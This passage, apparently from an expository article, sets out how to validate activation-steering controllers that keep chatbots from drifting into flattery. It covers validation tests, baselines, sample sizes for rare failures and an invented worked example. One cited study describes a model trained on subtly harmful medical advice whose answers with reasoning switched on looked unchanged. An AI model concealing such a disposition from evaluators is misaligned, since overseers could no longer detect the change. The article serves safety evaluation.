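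*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for large models trained on brain recordings, which doctors might one day use to plan treatments such as brain stimulation. The paper calls a model perturbationally valid if, after limited fitting to a new person, it correctly predicts responses to controlled inputs that were left out of the fitting.

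The researchers demonstrated the idea on artificial systems with one variable and two resting states, like a ball that can lie in either of two valleys. An input tilts the landscape and may send the ball over the ridge into the other valley. They trained neural networks with identical designs on 60 such systems, either left undisturbed or driven by random pulses. They then gave each network a few examples from each of 20 new systems and tested its predictions under new inputs.

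With two examples per new system, networks trained on driven systems had an average error of 0.62 in the predicted rate of change. To find out why, the researchers trained other networks on only part of the information. Networks trained on states that included the ridge between the valleys, but without inputs, had an error of 3.12. Networks trained with inputs, but only in the states that undisturbed systems visit, had an error of 1.61. Training on unusual states therefore didn't make up for the lack of inputs. In some cases, a network trained on undisturbed systems correctly predicted that the ball would cross the ridge despite getting the effect of the input wrong, so one correct outcome is weak evidence.

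The simulation was very favourable to learning because the networks received the exact state and its true rate of change, without noise. García Alanis and colleagues present the results as support for a principle of evaluation, not as an estimate of the benefit in real brains. The argument about b is stronger than the simulation because it follows from the equation. It also applies to chatbots. Users' messages disturb a chatbot, but they are a different input from a push at layer 20, so we can't learn the gain of the push from recordings of the chatbot's responses to messages.

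### A sequence of tests

The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding, so that an early failure saves the effort of running the later ones. The researcher has to set every limit before seeing the results.

| Test | Quantity to measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the toy variable in the activations | Agreement between the reading and people's ratings of the behaviour, on new conversations | The reading predicts the ratings no better than reply length does |
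| Move it | Change in rated behaviour per unit of push | Random vectors of equal size do as well, or reversing the push does not reverse the effect |
| Forecast responses to new pushes | Error in the forecast response at each later turn | The toy model does no better than repeating the average response to earlier pushes |
| Run the controller unchanged | The level where the behaviour settles, and the pushes that hold it there | Either lies outside the forecast range |
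| Check side effects | Change in each protected ability and behaviour, including under jailbreaks | The margin of error extends past the largest acceptable loss |
| Change the conditions | All the quantities above, separately for long sessions, each language and each model version | Any one condition falls outside its limits |
| Run a limited trial in service | Rate of serious failures, and behaviour after switching off | The rate could plausibly exceed the limit, or the effects of steering persist |

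If D is to serve as a state, the first test requires a good reading of D, and the researcher should also check whether earlier readings help to predict the next one once the current reading is known. If they do, D leaves out something that affects its later values.

A reading can also move while the behaviour stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful examples. Readings of the model's internal traits moved steadily as the harmful share increased. The answers also shifted when reasoning was switched off, but with reasoning on they were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. The study retrained the model rather than steering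 it, but a controller's designer should still check the reading against behaviour in every reasoning mode available to users.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) is the most useful example of how to test whether moving the variable changes behaviour. Luo, Liang and Xuan steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy and compared it with 320 random directions. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they matched the vectors by their effect on next-token probabilities for neutral prompts. For small pushes, this effect grows with the square of the strength, so a random vector with a quarter of the sycophancy vector's effect at the same strength needs its strength doubled to match.

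The random directions still produced 26.5 per cent of the steering vector's effect on average. Directions only partly aligned with the vector, with a cosine of about 0.3, produced 73 per cent. Reversing the vector reversed the effect, so direction did matter. But outperforming random directions evidently doesn't show that a vector is the one direction that represents sycophancy.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the vector made models more truthful or merely more disagreeable, using matched prompts in which the user was either wrong or right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. A controller meant to reduce flattery could easily pass a test that included only mistaken users by making the model contradict everyone.

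Researchers should report what share of samples a control moves the wrong way, as well as its average effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering worked on average, but 29 to 43 per cent of samples moved in the opposite direction. A control designed on a toy model with a single b would push all of those samples the wrong way.

A forecast should cover the timing of a push's effect as well as its size. In the toy model with b equal to 1, a single push of -1 lowers drift by 1 at the next turn. That effect is then multiplied by 0.9 each turn, so it is still 0.59 five turns later. If the real effect vanishes after one turn, the 0.9 is wrong for pushes, even if it describes undisturbed conversations well. Some forecasts should also involve stronger pushes than those used in fitting, because the effect can level off or reverse as pushes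 get stronger. Nettasinghe and Joseph's predictions for GPT-2-large partly meet this standard, but they came from a reduced model and concerned an internal score.

"Unchanged" in the fourth test means that nobody adjusts the gain after seeing how the full network responds. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to ordinary steering vectors in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choosing the strength once on separate calibration data and then freezing it. The method must then control its target, preserve the model's abilities and keep working under stress, such as role-play instructions or encoded text. They published full results on refusal for eight combinations of method and model, and none met all three requirements.

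Their stress test divides the steered score under stress by the steered score on plain prompts, so a low result could mean either that steering failed or that the model couldn't read the question. Several scores fell to about 0.5 when the text was in Base64, which encodes words as strings of letters and digits. An easy fix is to run the unsteered model under the same stress, which would show how much of the fall came from the encoding.

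*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for languages. On Gemma 2 2B, a difference-of-means vector made the target concept more prominent by 0.31 points, on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in four other languages. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Anyone who measured only the target concept would have concluded that the vector transferred perfectly. Forecasts like Ong and colleagues' can help decide which side effects to test first, but they don't justify leaving any untested.

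Before a trial on the deployed model, an operator could run the controller in the background, recording the changes it would make to the activations without applying them. This is an easy way to find false alarms and unusual readings, but it can't show the effects of the changes because none are made. The trial itself should randomly assign users to steered and unsteered versions of the model.

Turning off the control also needs to be tested. Setting the push to zero leaves altered keys and values in the cache, so the operator should also rebuild the cache from the text. The steered replies will still be in the conversation. The operator can compare the model's next replies with those of a never-steered copy that reads the same text.

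### Whether the toy model helped

A controller could pass every test in the table for reasons unrelated to its toy model. The designer might have chosen a good steering vector, or any moderate gain might have worked. Distinguishing these explanations requires several comparisons using the same prompts and judges.

| Comparison | Conclusion if it does as well as the toy-model controller |
|---|---|
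| Random vector of equal size | The direction of the push does not matter |
| Prompting | There is no need to alter the activations |
| Tuned fixed vector | Feedback adds nothing |
| The same controller with settings from a plain search | The toy model did not lead to better settings |

Prompting is a stronger baseline than it may seem. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring side effects on language quality, ability and safety. The best activation methods reached stronger effects than prompting could, but none exceeded the effect of the main prompting method without causing more side effects overall. The tests mostly used single replies from small models, and the overall side-effect score gives equal weight to eleven kinds of damage, which an operator might weigh differently. In Xenos and colleagues' 20-turn conversations, the effect of a system prompt faded,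 so prompting should be tested over the same long sessions as the controller.

The most direct test of the toy model's value is to compare its gain with one found by searching in the network. The researcher tries a range of gains in the network, keeps the best, and tests both gains on conversations not used in the search. If the toy model's gain performs better, or equally well after far fewer trials, the toy model helped.

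A toy model is more likely to reduce the number of trials needed to tune a controller than to improve the final result. In García Alanis and colleagues' simulation, networks trained on driven systems did best when only two to five examples from a new system were available, but an equation fitted directly to the new system did as well with about eight. Similarly, a toy model might give a designer a sensible first gain, but a search would match it with more data. A single gain takes few trials to find, so the toy model would help little. It could help much more if the designer had to set a different gain for each layer, plus integral terms, but a one-variable toy model can't be used to work out how those should differ.

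### How many conversations the tests need

If a serious failure occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n

so no failures in n trials bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. With 300 clean trials the rate could still be 1 per cent. Bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, all of them without a failure. After a single failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the same claim would take about 47,000. Even 1 in 10,000 is not negligible, since a service with a million conversations a day would have 100 failures a day at that rate.

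Comparing two versions of a model also takes large samples if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that harmful replies rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent under steering. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each version needs

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005²

or about 7,700 trials. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. With the four comparisons in the table, the toy-model controller and an unsteered model, that is six versions and about 46,000 trials. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take only about 2,300 per version. A test of a few hundred prompts, which is common in steering papers, would miss either rise more often than not.

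Both calculations assume independent trials, and the turns of a conversation are not independent. If the model has begun to flatter a user at turn 5, it will probably still be doing so at turn 6, so the second observation adds little. For conversations of m turns, where two turns in the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, the required number of replies grows by a factor of

1 + (m - 1) ρ

If every turn were independent, 7,700 replies, or 385 conversations, would be enough. With 20 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the number needed rises to about 37,000 replies, or 1,850 conversations.

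Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the margin of error for grouped data like this. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating all the questions as independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the precision that the wrong figure implied would take about nine times as much data. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements such calculations, and according to its accompanying paper, a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often small enough to be due to chance.

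Grouping also affects the bound on rare failures. Suppose an operator runs 100 scripted conversations 300 times each and sees no failures in 30,000 runs. If a script tends to fail either every time or never, the operator has only about 100 independent trials, and up to 3 per cent of scripts might fail. Adding new scripts would tighten the bound much more than repeating the same ones. However large the sample, the bound does not cover jailbreaks invented after the test, because the test conversations did not come from the same population as the future ones.

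Some designs need less data. Miller recommends giving both versions the same prompts and analysing the difference in scores on each, which removes much of the variation due to prompt difficulty. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. The benefit probably shrinks over long conversations, because the two versions soon produce different replies and users respond differently.

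The judge should also be tested. Luo and colleagues required their automatic judge to reach an agreement score of 0.80 with human ratings, but it reached only 0.56. If a judge misses 30 per cent of serious failures, bounding the rate of such failures at 1 in 10,000 takes about 43,000 trials with no detected failures, instead of 30,000. Kaplan recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then checking that the method detects changes of known size. Anyone who reports "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed.

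### An invented drift controller

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to stop its chatbot from becoming more flattering over long conversations. People rate the flattery in each reply, D, from 0 to 10. The designer assumes that D follows the usual rule with b equal to 1 and chooses a gain of 0.3, which should reduce flattery from 5 to 1.25. The controller reads layer 16 after each reply and applies a constant push at layer 20 throughout the next one, so its pushes can affect later readings only through the text.

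**Finding the variable.** On 500 new conversations, the flattery reading has a correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings, while reply length has a correlation of 0.2. Given the current reading, earlier ones add almost nothing to the prediction of the next. Without steering, flattery levels off near 5, as the toy model predicts.

During a single reply, a push of -1 along the direction lowers flattery by 0.4 points, and a push of +1 raises it by the same amount. Random vectors of equal size change it by 0.05, so the effect depends on the direction. The model still agrees with users who are right. But the toy model forecast drops of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 over three turns, and the actual drops are 0.4, 0.36 and 0.32. They shrink at about the forecast rate but are only about 40% as large, so the original controller fails this test. If the company had run it anyway, flattery would have settled at 2.3.

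The company changes b to 0.4 and raises the gain to 0.75, which keeps their product at 0.3. It then predicts that pushes of -0.5 and -2 will cause drops of 0.2 and 0.8, allowing an error of 0.15. The actual drops are 0.2 and 0.7. The revised equation passes, but it now contains a coefficient measured in the network, which makes it partly a reduced model.

The company forecasts that if it runs the controller unchanged, flattery will settle between 1.0 and 1.5, with an average push between -0.75 and -1.15. Flattery settles at 1.3 and the push averages -0.98, both within the forecast ranges, so the controller passes.

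Of the alternatives to the feedback controller, prompting reduces flattery to 1.9, and a tuned fixed vector reduces it to 1.25 with ordinary users. Feedback is clearly worth using, because when users fish for compliments, flattery rises to 4.25 with the fixed vector but only to about 2 with the feedback controller, as in the original drift example. However, the gain can also be found by a plain search. Testing ten gains on 200 conversations each leads to a choice of 0.8, and flattery settles at 1.2, which is no worse than with the designed controller. The search takes 2,000 conversations, while measuring b for the equation took 400, so the only benefit of using the equation was 1,600 fewer conversations of tuning.

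**Checking side effects.** The company will accept a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in harmful replies to jailbreaks. In 7,700 independent requests per version, the unsteered model gives 77 harmful replies and the steered one 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that steering has no side effect. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.64, so the true rise could exceed the limit. The company runs one larger test with 30,000 new requests per version and counts 300 harmful replies from the unsteered model and 345 from the steered one. The upper end of the interval is now a rise of 0.32 points, so the controller passes this check. It also passes the checks on the other abilities and behaviours on the company's list.

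**Changing the conditions.** Sessions of 60 turns stay within the limits. In Swahili, ordinary replies score 2 points too high for flattery, so the controller pushes too hard. Flattery drops to the bottom of the scale and the replies sound cold, so the company restricts the controller to English. It then tries the next version of the model, in which b has fallen to 0.25. Flattery settles at 1.7, outside the forecast range. The company can still try the controller on the current version, but it will have to measure b again and repeat the later tests before it updates the model.

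**Trying it in service.** The company randomly assigns English-speaking users to a steered group and an unsteered group of 30,000 each, and follows one conversation per user. If the controller computes a push stronger than -2, the strongest one tested, the software switches it off and rebuilds the cache. The company has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for serious failures, such as a cold reply to someone in distress. Reviewers find one serious failure among the steered conversations, which means the rate could be as high as 1 in 6,300. The company switches the controller off because it has not shown that the controller meets the limit.
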